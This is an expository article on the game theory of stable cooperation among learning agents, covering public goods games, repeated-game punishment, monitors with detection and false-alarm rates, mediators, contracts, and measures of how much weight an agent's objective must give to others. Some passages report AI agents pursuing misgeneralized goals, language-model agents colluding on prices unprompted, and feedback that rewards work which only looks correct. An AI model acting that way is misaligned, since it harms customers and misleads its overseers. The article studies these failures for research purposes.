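# When Learning Agents Keep to Shared Rules: The Stability of Cooperation Under Diverging Objectives

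## Agents, learned objectives and shared rules: what stability means

In computer science, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Many agents now share a setting with others, such as the pricing programs of competing shops, language models that divide up a task, or simulated players in a game. These groups usually work under rules. For example, a marketplace may forbid its sellers to agree on prices, or an operator may cap how much computing time each agent can use. But each agent was trained on an objective, and the rules may be a small part of that objective or no part of it. The problem of stable cooperation is whether the agents follow the rules anyway, and continue to follow them. Economists and biologists studied this problem in people and animals long before anyone studied it in software.

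### What training leaves behind

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that the rewarded actions become more likely. The designer chooses the reward, but the trained agent can pursue a different goal from the one the designer intended, even when the reward contains no mistake. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which reaching a coin earned the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour either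 goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) explains more generally that two settings of a network's parameters can both score well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs, and that the training score does not determine which setting training produces.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin. But this works for the variations that somebody thought to include.

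An agent's learned objective is what its training has led it to pursue, treated here as fixed while the agent acts. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) objected that researchers observe only behaviour and so cannot know which goal a system has learned, if any. It rated the evidence for misgeneralized goals as weak. Newer work makes the notion of a learned objective easier to defend, at least as a summary of behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, or first one shape and then another. They then had the agents choose between pairs of objects that training had never set against each other. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices predicted which object it would favour in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time. Preferences from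 the first stage of training also persisted through a second stage that did not reward them. These were small networks in toy mazes, so the results do not establish that a large language model has a single objective. For language-model agents, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human feedback may reward answers that look correct over work that is correct. In a long task, even a small gap of this sort can affect many later actions before anyone detects it.

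An agent can change its behaviour while its objective stays fixed. A chess program aims to win every game but plays different moves against different opponents. An agent that pursues only its own payoff will keep a rule where violations are penalised and break it where they are not, and it may discover which situation it is in as it acts. Language-model agents can adapt in this way without any change to their parameters, because their input includes a record of recent events. A group's conduct can therefore change a great deal even if every member's objective stays the same.

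### Rules, norms and sanctions

A shared rule is a statement of what agents in a group may or must do, whoever made it. A violation is an action that breaks the rule, and a sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent for a violation. A norm is a shared rule that the agents uphold through their own expectations and sanctions. For example, a spending cap that an operator writes and enforces alone is a shared rule but not a norm. It becomes a norm if the agents also expect each other to respect the cap and refuse to deal with an agent that overspends.

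Sontuoso (2024), in *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms*, gives the game-theoretic definition of a social norm. A pattern of behaviour is a social norm when each player's choice is the best reply to the others' choices, given some preference for conforming, and when the players are right about what the others will do and what they consider appropriate. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) separates norms from conventions, which carry no expectation of sanctions, and from moral rules, which people follow out of conviction regardless of what others do.

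A norm can meet these definitions without being useful. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that group enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule, including dress codes and greeting rituals. A rule's stability is therefore not evidence that the rule is good.

The definitions do require that agents can break the rule, since otherwise there is no question of whether they will keep it. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated world of cafés and shops on this principle. An agent can walk through a forbidden door, but it then incurs a penalty and is marked with a red cross that everyone can see. The alternative is to lock the door. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls this regimentation, meaning that the designer makes violation impossible, and contrasts it with enforcement, which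 detects and sanctions violations.

An agent is divergent if its learned objective ranks breaking a shared rule above following it in some situation the agent meets. Because this depends on the situation, the same agent can be divergent in one group but not in another that sanctions violations more heavily. Some violations come instead from agents that have not worked out what the rule is.

### Four agents and a common pool

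Four agents each hold 1 unit, which they can either contribute to a common pool or keep. Each contributed unit returns 0.4 units to every agent, including the contributor. The shared rule is "contribute". If k agents contribute, each contributor ends up with 0.4k units, and each agent that keeps its unit ends up with 1 + 0.4k.

| The agent's own action | No other contributes | One other | Two others | All three others |
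|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Withholds | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

If all four agents contribute, each gets 1.6. If none contributes, each gets 1. An agent that withholds alone gets 2.2, and one that contributes alone gets 0.4. Whatever the others do, an agent gets 0.6 more by withholding, because it keeps a whole unit and gives up only the 0.4 that would have come back to it. When one agent breaks the rule while the others keep it, it gains 0.6 and the other three lose 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, so the group is 0.6 worse off.

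This is a social dilemma because each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Games of this type are social dilemmas whenever a contributed unit returns less than 1 to its contributor and more than 1 to the whole group (here 0.4 and 1.6). The group size and the return come from Fehr and Gächter's experiments with human subjects in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999). Researchers now test language models on similar games; *Coopshift* (2026) uses groups of three and five, with returns from 0.4 to 0.8.

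A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is strict if any agent that did so would do worse. In a single round without sanctions, universal withholding is a strict equilibrium, since the first agent to contribute would drop from 1 to 0.4. Universal contribution is not an equilibrium. It can become one if an outside monitor catches and penalizes every violation. With a penalty of 0.6, a lone withholder gets 1.6, the same as a contributor. Universal contribution is then a Nash equilibrium but not a strict one, and agents can drift away from it without lowering their own payoffs. With a penalty of 0.7, the withholder gets only 1.5, and the equilibrium is strict.

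A charge that deters agents at low stakes may fail at higher ones. If each agent held 2 units, withholding both would gain it 1.2, and the charge of 0.7 would no longer deter anyone. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to training. They argue that a reward can only teach an agent to weigh a norm against other gains, so a large enough gain will override the norm. Their argument is about what a reward can express, and they allow that something more like a firm constraint might still form inside a network. A sanction is by definition a loss to be weighed against the gain from violation, so a group that depends on sanctions needs those gains to stay smaller than the sanctions.

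So far we have treated the payoffs in the table as the agents' objectives, but the two can differ. An agent that pursues only its own payoff is divergent in the unsanctioned game, because withholding scores 0.6 higher. An agent that counted the others' losses fully as its own would score the same violation at 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it would comply even without a sanction. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) offers one way to measure how much weight on the others' payoffs is enough.

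People respond to more than the payoffs in the table. In Fehr and Gächter's sessions without punishment, between 53 and 75% of subjects contributed nothing in the last of ten rounds, which is roughly what we would expect from the payoffs. When subjects could pay to reduce each other's earnings, many did, although it brought them no material benefit and subjects who cared only about money would never have done it. With this option, in the treatment most favourable to a common standard, 82.5% of subjects contributed everything in the final round.

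### Cooperating and keeping the rule

In the public goods example, the rule requires exactly what is best for the four agents, so keeping the rule means cooperating. This does not always hold. Suppose four agents set prices for four competing firms. Each could win customers by undercutting the rest, but all four earn more if none does. The firms face the same dilemma, with a high price in place of a contribution. Firms that keep the price high together are cooperating, but if they do so by agreement, they are breaking competition law. Their customers pay the higher price, and the firms' payoff table does not include the customers' payoffs.

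*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which language-model agents divided up products or softened competition without being told to collude, while each pursued its assigned goal. Pricing algorithms in real markets raise the same concern. In such cases, anything that strengthens cooperation among the agents, such as a long relationship, a good memory for who undercut whom or a readiness to retaliate, also entrenches the violation. Cooperation is therefore evidence of rule-keeping only if the rule requires it.

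An agent can also cause harm by following a rule or do good by breaking one. *Follow the Norm* (2026) describes a system so rigidly honest that it discloses private information, and another that breaks a norm of loyalty by reporting fraud.

### Three senses of "stable"

"Stable" can mean that no single agent gains by breaking a rule, that learning agents return to compliance after a disturbance, or that compliance survives when newcomers replace some of the agents or when some agents are divergent. A group can be stable in one of these senses but not in the others, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the agents do the sanctioning instead of an outside monitor. Each agent that contributes reduces each withholder's payoff by 0.25 and, on an assumption that favors compliance, loses nothing by doing so.

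When all four agents contribute, each receives 1.6. An agent that withheld alone would incur three charges, 0.75 in total, and end up with 1.45. Every agent would lose by violating the rule alone, so universal contribution is a strict equilibrium. Showing this requires checking only what happens when one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs.

Learning agents experiment, make errors and adjust to what the others did last. If one agent withholds for a few rounds by accident, it would gain 0.15 by returning to the rule. But each of the other three has noticed, or soon will, that a second withholder would face only two sanctioners and so earn 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, against 1.2 for contributing. If the stray agent adjusts first, compliance returns. If one of the others does, the sanctions weaken further and everyone ends up withholding. Although the equilibrium is strict, whether the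 group recovers depends on how the agents learn. The definition of an equilibrium does not cover learning, so results on it need separate proofs and simulations.

A permanent change in membership disrupts cooperation more than an accident does. If one agent is replaced with another that withholds regardless of the penalty, the remaining three are always in the position just described, where each gains 0.1 by withholding. One divergent agent out of four is then enough to end cooperation. With charges of 0.35, the other three would continue to cooperate, since two sanctioners would take 0.7 from the next violator. The number of divergent agents the group can tolerate therefore depends on the details of enforcement, and an equilibrium check on four identical agents does not reveal it.

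A newcomer can also do damage because it does not know the rule. In NormGym, the newcomer had 200 steps to infer a hidden, arbitrary norm from the others' conduct and the red crosses. The best language model that Li and colleagues tested then completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves but made poor use of sanctions on others. Wynn and colleagues had agents refuse to share their reasoning with a newcomer that ignored the group's norm. The newcomer did not learn the norm from a record of past rounds, even when it ran on a much stronger model. Both experiments deliberately left the rule unstated. An operator who can write the rule into the instructions should have an easier time, though many of the expectations in a working group are unwritten.

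No one kind of evidence covers all of this. A proof covers every agent that meets its assumptions, but no others. As Sontuoso observes, classical game theory identifies equilibria but generally does not explain how agents reach them, while evolutionary models do explain this but can give very different answers after small changes in their parameters. Simulations can follow agents through learning processes too complicated to solve on paper, but only for the algorithms and environment the programmer chose. Experiments on language models test the kind of system that companies deploy, but under prompts and payoffs that companies may never use. Field records come from settings with real stakes and rules, but investigators usually see prices or logs and seldom objectives, and they cannot rerun the market without the agents.

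## When keeping the rule pays: repetition, sanctions, mediators and contracts

An agent that cares only about its own payoff keeps a rule when breaking it would lower that payoff. In the public goods example, an agent gains 0.6 by withholding, so the rule "contribute" needs withholding to also bring a loss of at least 0.6. The other agents can impose this loss through their later behaviour, an outside monitor can impose it as a penalty, or the agents can bind themselves before they act. Game theorists have proved that each of these methods can work on entirely selfish agents under certain conditions.

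### Meeting again

Suppose the four agents play repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability δ, the continuation probability, that they play another. Every agent contributes in the first round and keeps contributing until someone withholds. After that, every agent withholds forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

If all four comply, each gets 1.6 per round. An agent that withholds gets 2.2 in that round and 1 in every later round. To compare the two, take the expected total payoff and divide it by the expected number of rounds, which is 1/(1 − δ). The round of the violation then has weight 1 − δ and all later rounds together have weight δ. Complying is at least as good as withholding if

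1.6 ≥ 2.2(1 − δ) + δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The same answer follows from counting rounds. Withholding gains 0.6 once and loses 0.6 in every later round, so it stops paying once the agent expects at least one more round, and at δ = 0.5 it expects exactly one.

The threat is credible because withholding is each agent's best reply once the others withhold. Strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if they remain best replies after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if every agent followed them. No harsher threat is available in this game, since an agent that withholds gets at least 1 whatever the others do. So no strategies can keep four selfish agents contributing in every round when δ is below 0.5.

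Cooperation requires a higher δ when punishment is milder or starts later. If the agents punish for only two rounds and then resume contributing, the condition becomes δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.62. If they discover the violation only after five rounds of withholding and then punish forever, δ must be at least 0.87.

### The folk theorem

The example is one case of a much more general result, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Each player has a floor, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold them, which is 1 in the public goods example. If the players put enough weight on the future, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every player more than their floor is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. In the paper's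 prisoner's dilemma, the two-player version of the problem, the required weight is also one half, and below it the players defect in every round of every equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the players see each other's past actions. With three or more players, it also requires full dimensionality, which means roughly that one player's payoff can be raised or lowered separately from the others'. Fudenberg and Maskin gave a three-player game that doesn't meet this condition. All three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can punish another player without suffering equally, and no equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, although the floor is 0. The public goods example meets the condition, since changing who contributes changes who gains.

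The condition matters because punishing can hurt the punisher. An agent may be tempted to keep the rule itself but leave the sanctioning to others, which is called second-order free-riding. If agents are threatened with punishment for failing to punish, and others for failing to punish them, and so on, each punishment may have to last longer than the one before. Agents give little weight to punishments in the distant future when δ is below 1. Fudenberg and Maskin instead had the players reward those who carried out a punishment, which requires a way to reward them without also rewarding the offender. The grim trigger avoids this difficulty in the public goods example because a selfish agent would withhold in a single round anyway.

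Cooperation also requires that the agents not know which round is the last. If they did, everyone would withhold in that round, because a violation could have no later consequences. Nothing the agents did in the next-to-last round could then change what happened in the last, so everyone would withhold there too, and so on back to the first round.

A little doubt about the other agents can repair this. Suppose each agent has a small chance of being one that follows the grim trigger whatever its interests. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that selfish agents will then behave the same way while the end is far off, because withholding would end the cooperation for good. If the chance is 10% for each agent, the chance that all three of the others are of this type is one in a thousand, and the bound in the proof guarantees contributions only while more than about 3,000 rounds remain. Cooperation might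 last longer, but the proof does not guarantee it in a game of a hundred rounds.

The folk theorem shows that repeated play can sustain many rules, including some that are hard to defend. One such rule is that three agents contribute and the fourth never does. The contributors get 1.2 each and the exempt agent gets 2.2, so everyone is above the floor of 1. A contributor that withheld would get 1.8 once and 1 from then on, so the grim trigger deters withholding if δ is at least 0.75. This is the mathematical counterpart of the observation by Wynn and colleagues that group enforcement can hold almost any arbitrary rule in place.

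### Penalties, detection and false alarms

The outside monitor considered earlier caught every violation. Suppose instead that it detects each one with a fixed probability p and then imposes a sanction F. The expected sanction is pF, and a selfish agent that weighs gains and losses by their probabilities complies if

pF ≥ 0.6.

A sanction of 2 therefore works only if the monitor detects at least 30% of violations. If it detects only 10%, the sanction has to be 6, which is more than the 2.2 a lone withholder has at the end of the round. If the monitor can take at most 2.2, it must detect at least 27% of violations.

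This kind of enforcement has an advantage over the grim trigger because the gain of 0.6 does not depend on what the other agents do. When pF exceeds 0.6, each agent does better by contributing, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to contribute. But this result depends on p staying fixed, and inspectors who choose whether to check may stop checking once everyone complies.

Monitors also penalize compliant agents by mistake. If this happens with probability q, compliance no longer avoids the sanction entirely, and the condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ 0.6. With a sanction of 2 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor must catch at least 40% of violations, and each compliant agent loses an average of 0.2 per round to false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, that loss rises to 0.6, and the agents are no better off than if there were no rule and nobody contributed.

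When the agents do the punishing themselves, a false alarm can interrupt cooperation for the whole group. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this for a cartel whose firms have agreed to restrict output to keep the price high. The firms can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is weak. They therefore set a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all produce the larger, competitive quantity for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output.

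In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, because the extra profit from overproducing is balanced by the greater risk of setting off a price war. Price wars still occur whenever demand is weak enough. Every firm joins in even though it knows that nobody cheated, because producing the competitive quantity is its best reply when the others are doing the same. If firms ignored low prices whenever they believed nobody had cheated, they would always ignore them, and overproducing would not risk a price war.

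The public goods example illustrates how false alarms lower payoffs. Suppose the agents cannot see each other's contributions and rely on an alarm that all of them hear. It goes off after every violation, but also after 10% of the rounds in which everyone contributed. With δ = 0.9 and permanent punishment, the average payoff per round drops from 1.6 to 1.32, although no agent has broken the rule. If the agents withhold for two rounds after an alarm and then resume, the average is 1.51. A one-round punishment would lower the average less but is too weak to deter violations, so with a noisy alarm the agents do best with the mildest punishment that still deters.

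People may not choose that one. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports an experiment whose treatments included Green and Porter's assumptions. Permanent price wars described the participants' behaviour better than temporary ones did, and monitoring was a key factor in whether they colluded. These results concern price-fixing, but the calculation is the same for agents that follow a legitimate rule.

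Green and Porter also assumed that all firms see the same price. If each agent instead relied on its own private signal, one might start punishing while the others kept cooperating, and the others could not tell its punishment from a violation.

### Norms as public signals

A public signal can tell each agent what to do as well as report violations. Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which agents receive related signals and each does best by following its own as long as the others follow theirs. Herbert Gintis later proposed correlated equilibrium as a model of social norms. Puelma Touzel, in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, works through the standard example of two drivers approaching a crossing from different roads.

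Each driver can stop or go. If both stop, each gets 3. If one goes and the other stops, the first gets 3.5 and the second gets 1. If both go, they crash and each gets 0. Without a signal, the only equilibrium that treats the drivers alike is for each to stop with probability 2/3. Each then gets about 2.33 on average, and they sometimes crash.

With traffic lights, both drivers see red a third of the time. Otherwise one sees red and the other green, and each driver is equally likely to get the green. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red and will stop, so going is better (3.5 against 3 for stopping). For a driver who sees red, the other is equally likely to have red or green. Stopping is then worth 2 on average and going 1.75, so stopping is better. Both drivers obey out of self-interest, they never crash, and each averages 2.5.

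The signal has to coordinate the drivers while leaving a driver who sees red unsure whether the other is stopping too. If both lights were red more than half the time, a driver who saw red could be fairly confident that the other was stopping, and would gain by running the light.

Puelma Touzel's account builds on work by Morsky and Akçay, who describe a norm as a pair of beliefs, one about what I should do and one about what the other agent will do. They call a norm consistent if acting on the first belief is a best reply to others who follow the same norm. This is close to Sontuoso's definition, with the signal added. It explains how a norm can hold without sanctions and without anyone wanting to conform for its own sake.

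But it does not explain compliance in a single round of the public goods example. Whatever the others do, an agent gains 0.6 by withholding its contribution, so no signal about the others can make contributing its best reply. Signals can help once repetition or sanctions have made compliance worthwhile. For example, if one agent must sanction a violation at a loss to itself, each would prefer that another did it, much as each driver would prefer that the other stopped. A public rota can assign the turns.

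### One theorem for four arrangements

A theorem in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several older results. It applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium and another combination of actions that would give every agent more. In the public goods example, every agent withholds in equilibrium, but all would get more if everyone contributed. In such games, the agents can obtain the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium under any of four arrangements: repetition, reputation, a mediator or a contract. Repetition and reputation require a high enough continuation probability. None of the four adds or removes payoff from outside, as a monitor's penalty does, and agents can still take any action they could take before.

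The proofs share the logic of the grim trigger. The agents play the better combination as long as everyone does so, and otherwise fall back on the equilibrium. This is the argument already given for repetition.

A mediator makes the same threat work within a single round. It is a trusted third party that agents can let decide for them, and it publishes in advance what it will do. Suppose it will contribute for everyone if all four agents delegate, but withhold for those who delegated if any agent does not. If the other three delegate, an agent that also delegates gets 1.6. If it stays out, the mediator withholds for the other three and the agent gets at most 1, so delegating is its best reply. No agent can free-ride, because the mediator contributes for all four or for none. This also makes the plan fragile, since one agent that refuses to delegate ends cooperation for the other three.

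A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose the four agents sign one that lets each contributor collect 0.25 from each of the other three. When all contribute, the payments cancel out and each agent keeps 1.6. An agent that withholds alone pays 0.75 and collects nothing, which leaves it with 1.45. Contributing costs an agent 0.6 and earns it 0.75 in payments, so it comes out 0.15 ahead whatever the others do. Any payment above 0.2 from each agent would make contributing the better choice.

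Without a contract, contributors charged withholders 0.25 each, and this deterrent weakened as more agents withheld. Under the contract, a contributor collects from everyone, including the other contributors, so the incentive to contribute is as strong when three agents withhold as when none does.

Selfish agents still have to adopt the mediator or sign the contract. Tewolde and colleagues let each agent propose one, had the agents vote, and put the winning proposal into effect. A contract also needed every agent's acceptance before it took effect. In their equilibrium, each agent proposes and approves only the arrangement described above and refuses to take part if anything else wins. Signing then gives an agent a payoff of 1.6 instead of 1. Requiring everyone's acceptance matters because earlier work they cite showed that promises of payment made by one side alone do not produce cooperation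 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Reputation works for agents that keep changing partners, but it requires detailed records. All agents start out labelled "good", and an agent becomes "bad" if it withholds when all its partners are good. Agents contribute in a group of good agents and withhold if any member is bad. To apply the labels correctly, an agent must know whom its partners met before and whom those earlier partners had met, because withholding counts as punishment rather than a violation if any partner was bad. With records of only the partners' own past rounds, Tewolde and colleagues could prove a weaker result, that cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium but may rest on threats that the agents would have no interest in carrying out.

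In theory, all four arrangements can sustain full cooperation, but when the same researchers tested them on language-model agents, some worked far better than others. Each also depends on an assumption of the theorem. The mediator must do what it announced. A contract needs someone to enforce it, and the agents need a means of payment worth as much to the recipient as to the payer.

### Which equilibrium, and whose rule

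Proving that a cooperative equilibrium exists does not show that the agents will ever reach it. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal violation remains a subgame perfect equilibrium under all four arrangements. An agent that contributes alone is still no better off. Delegating to the mediator achieves nothing if nobody else delegates, and accepting the contract changes nothing if the others will reject it. A group that starts out distrustful can therefore stay that way indefinitely without any member making a mistake. Of the devices considered here, only the outside monitor with a fixed detection rate and a large enough sanction rules this out.

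The usual solution is for the agents or their operators to agree on the better equilibrium. Talk alone does not solve a one-round dilemma, because an agent that has promised to contribute still gains 0.6 by withholding. Agreement is more effective in a repeated game, because once the agents expect each other to follow the grim trigger, none gains by departing from it if δ is at least 0.5. Green and Porter made a similar assumption about their cartel. They allowed that firms might arrive at a trigger price tacitly, but thought an explicit agreement more natural for a scheme that needs such close coordination. An operator that deploys all the agents can write the agreement into their instructions.

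Agents find it harder to agree when there are several good rules and they prefer different ones. In the original public goods example, universal contribution is the obvious choice. Exempting one agent benefits that agent, but it lowers the total and leaves the worst-off agents with less, so no impartial standard would favour it. When the agents are alike but each good outcome benefits some more than others, they can also toss a coin publicly to choose between the outcomes, which gives every agent the same chance.

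Agents that differ from each other can't solve this problem so easily. Suppose the fourth agent can get 1.5 from a unit it keeps, perhaps because its computing time is worth more elsewhere, while a contributed unit still returns 0.4 to everyone. If all contribute, each gets 1.6, so three of the agents gain 0.6 but the fourth gains only 0.1. This rule gives the largest total. A rule that excuses the fourth agent from one round in three gives a slightly smaller total, but each agent gains about 0.47. Both rules are defensible, and patient enough agents could sustain either. But if three agents follow the first rule and the fourth follows the second, the others will see its first excused round as a violation. If they use grim triggers, they will then stop cooperating permanently, even though no agent was trying to exploit another.

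Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, produced this kind of failure in simulations. They trained pairs of agents separately, then had them play each other, as might happen when two companies deploy negotiating programs. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the separately trained agents typically cooperated. In games with several good outcomes and unequal players, performance fell slightly when both agents had been trained on the same standard of fairness and much more when the standards differed. In one of these games, an agent treated some of its partner's moves as defection and punished them, although the partner was following its own impartial standard.

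A coin toss can settle such a dispute only if the agents agree beforehand to let it decide, because tossing a coin itself meets one of the contested standards. In one of their games, one outcome gave the largest total payoff and the other gave the best result for the worse-off player. A fair coin toss between the two maximized the product of the players' payoffs, a third standard with its own defenders.

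Stastny and colleagues also tried agents that accept more than one standard. When such an agent notices that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again from its list before it considers punishing. In the simpler of their two unequal games, coordination then failed only if the two lists shared no standard. But a partner can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts either standard will end up following the one a stubborn partner insists on, so each operator would like its own agent to be the stubborn one. Two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing from each other, which gives both operators a reason to lengthen the lists. The simulations also assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs. Agents from rival companies may not know them, and their operators may have reasons to misstate them.

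## How closely an agent's objective must match the group's

Repetition, penalties, mediators and contracts can lead even agents that care only about their own payoffs to cooperate. An agent that also gives some weight to the other agents' payoffs, or to following the rule, needs less outside pressure, and with enough weight it needs none. In the public goods example, an agent that withholds gains 0.6 and lowers the other three agents' combined payoff by 1.2. The weight it needs to cooperate without outside pressure depends on these two numbers, and researchers have expressed that weight on several scales.

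### Two measures of the same gap

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer add α times the group's total payoff to each agent's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total is also a Nash equilibrium. In the public goods example, the total is 6.4 if all four agents contribute and 5.8 if one withholds. Withholding raises the agent's own payoff by 0.6 and lowers the total by 0.6, so it changes the agent's adjusted payoff by 0.6 − 0.6α. The agent no longer gains by withholding once α reaches 1.

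The same method works for other games. The α that the best outcome needs is the largest ratio of an agent's gain to the fall in the total, across all changes of action that would tempt an agent away from that outcome. For a public goods game with n agents and a multiplier m (the total return on a contributed unit, here 4 × 0.4 = 1.6), this α is (1 − m/n)/(m − 1).

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) instead have each agent keep a share s of its reward and split the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest share agents can keep while cooperation remains their best choice whatever the others do. In the example, a unit an agent withholds is worth s to it. A unit it contributes is worth 0.4, because all four agents receive 0.4 and each gives away as much as it gets back. Contributing is at least as good as withholding if s is at most 0.4, so s\* = 0.4.

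A harder dilemma has a higher selfishness level, α, and a lower self-interest level, s\*, because α is the concern for the group that must be added and s\* is the self-interest that can remain. If agents have no reason to withhold, α is 0 and s\* is 1. With four agents, s\* cannot fall below 0.25, since at that share every agent receives a quarter of the total and wants whatever makes the total largest.

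Both results describe the same objective. At α = 1, an agent counts its own payoff twice, once directly and once as part of the total, and counts each other agent's payoff once. At s = 0.4, it keeps 0.4 of its own reward and receives 0.2 of each other agent's reward. Either way, it gives another agent's payoff half the weight of its own. In the rest of this section, λ denotes this relative weight, so the example requires λ of at least 0.5.

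The measures can disagree in other games because the selfishness level is the concern for others needed to sustain cooperation once agents expect it, while the self-interest level reflects how much is needed if they might not. Suppose two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and its partner gets 3. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But an agent that expects its partner to defect will defect too. For cooperation to be its best choice even then, it can keep at most two thirds of its reward, so the self-interest level is two thirds.

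Whom an agent cares about also matters. Willis and colleagues describe three agents in a ring, each of which can either take 1 for itself or give 3 to the next agent. If agents share part of their rewards equally among the others, each can keep at most 60% of its own reward before taking becomes the better choice. If each shares only with the agent whose choice affects it, it can keep 75%. In a ring of ten, the limit falls to 25% with equal sharing but stays at 75% when each agent shares only with that neighbour. In the public goods example, choosing whom to share with doesn't let agents keep more, because each agent's contribution benefits all the others equally.

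### Caring about the group and caring about the rule

An agent can also value keeping the rule for its own sake. Suppose its objective is its own payoff, plus λ times the other agents' payoffs, plus a fixed amount ρ if it keeps the rule. Contributing costs it 0.6 and brings the others 1.2, so it contributes if

1.2λ + ρ ≥ 0.6.

An agent with λ = 0.5 and no attachment to the rule meets this condition, and so does one with ρ = 0.6 that is indifferent to the others. An agent with λ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.3 also meets it. All three behave identically in the example, so an observer who sees only their contributions cannot tell which motive they have.

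The motives respond differently to higher stakes. If each agent holds 2 units, an agent that withholds both gains 1.2, and the others lose 2.4. The agent with λ = 0.5 still contributes, because the harm it considers has doubled along with its gain. The agent with ρ = 0.6 withholds, because its gain has doubled while ρ has stayed fixed, just as a fixed penalty failed to deter violations when the stakes doubled.

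Concern for the others and attachment to the rule lead to opposite choices when the rule harms the group. Suppose the pool becomes less productive, so that each contributed unit returns only 0.2 to each agent. Contributing a unit then lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.8 and raises the others' combined payoff by 0.6, so the condition for contributing becomes 0.6λ + ρ ≥ 0.8. An agent with λ = 1 and no attachment to the rule counts everyone's payoff equally and withholds, which is best for the group. An agent with ρ = 0.8 and no concern for the others contributes. If all four agents are like this second one, each ends up with 0.8, when each would have had 1 if all had withheld.

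An operator might prefer either agent. The agent that cares about the group avoids wasteful rules, but it will also break a good rule that it wrongly believes is wasteful. The group it cares about also may not include everyone the rule protects. For example, four pricing agents with a high λ towards each other have a stronger motive to keep prices high together, and only ρ, their attachment to competition law, counteracts that motive. Training that includes only rules that benefit the group will reward concern for the group and attachment to rules equally, like the two goals in Langosco and colleagues' coin game.

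### The same objective in a larger group

The same objective can be enough to sustain cooperation in one group but not in another. Agents with λ = 0.55 and no attachment to the rule contribute in a group of four, because withholding scores 0.6 − 0.55 × 1.2 = −0.06. In a group of eight with the same multiplier of 1.6, each contributed unit returns 0.2 to each agent. Withholding then gains an agent 0.8 and reduces the others' combined payoff by 1.4. It scores 0.8 − 0.55 × 1.4 = 0.03, so all eight agents withhold.

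| | Four agents, return 0.4 | Eight agents, return 0.2 | Eight agents, return 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from withholding | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Loss to the others | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| λ needed | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Selfishness level | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| Self-interest level | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The last column shows that cooperation can be easier to sustain in larger groups. If each agent still receives 0.4 from every contributed unit, a contribution helps more agents as the group grows, so less concern for each of them is enough. An operator therefore has to know whether new members reduce what each agent receives from a contribution. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the required λ rises with group size but never exceeds 1/1.6, or 0.625, so an agent with that much concern for the others would contribute in a group of any size.

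The self-interest level is 0.4 in both the first and last columns, but the required λ falls by more than half because the 60% that each agent gives away is spread over seven others instead of three. Self-interest levels in groups of different sizes therefore can't be used to compare how much an agent cares about each of the others.

### Agents that act for someone else

So far the payoffs have belonged to the agents. In practice, an agent usually acts for a principal, such as a person or company, and the outcome matters because of how it affects the principal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this with two sets of payoffs over the same outcomes, one for the agents and one for the principals. Each principal has one agent, and only the agents act.

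In their example, two self-driving cars can each take the autobahn or a road along the beachfront. A car alone on the autobahn gets a payoff of 6, and a car alone on the beachfront gets 2. If both take the autobahn, congestion reduces each car's payoff to 3, and if both take the beachfront, each gets 0. The autobahn is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and average 3, although they would average 4 with one car on each road.

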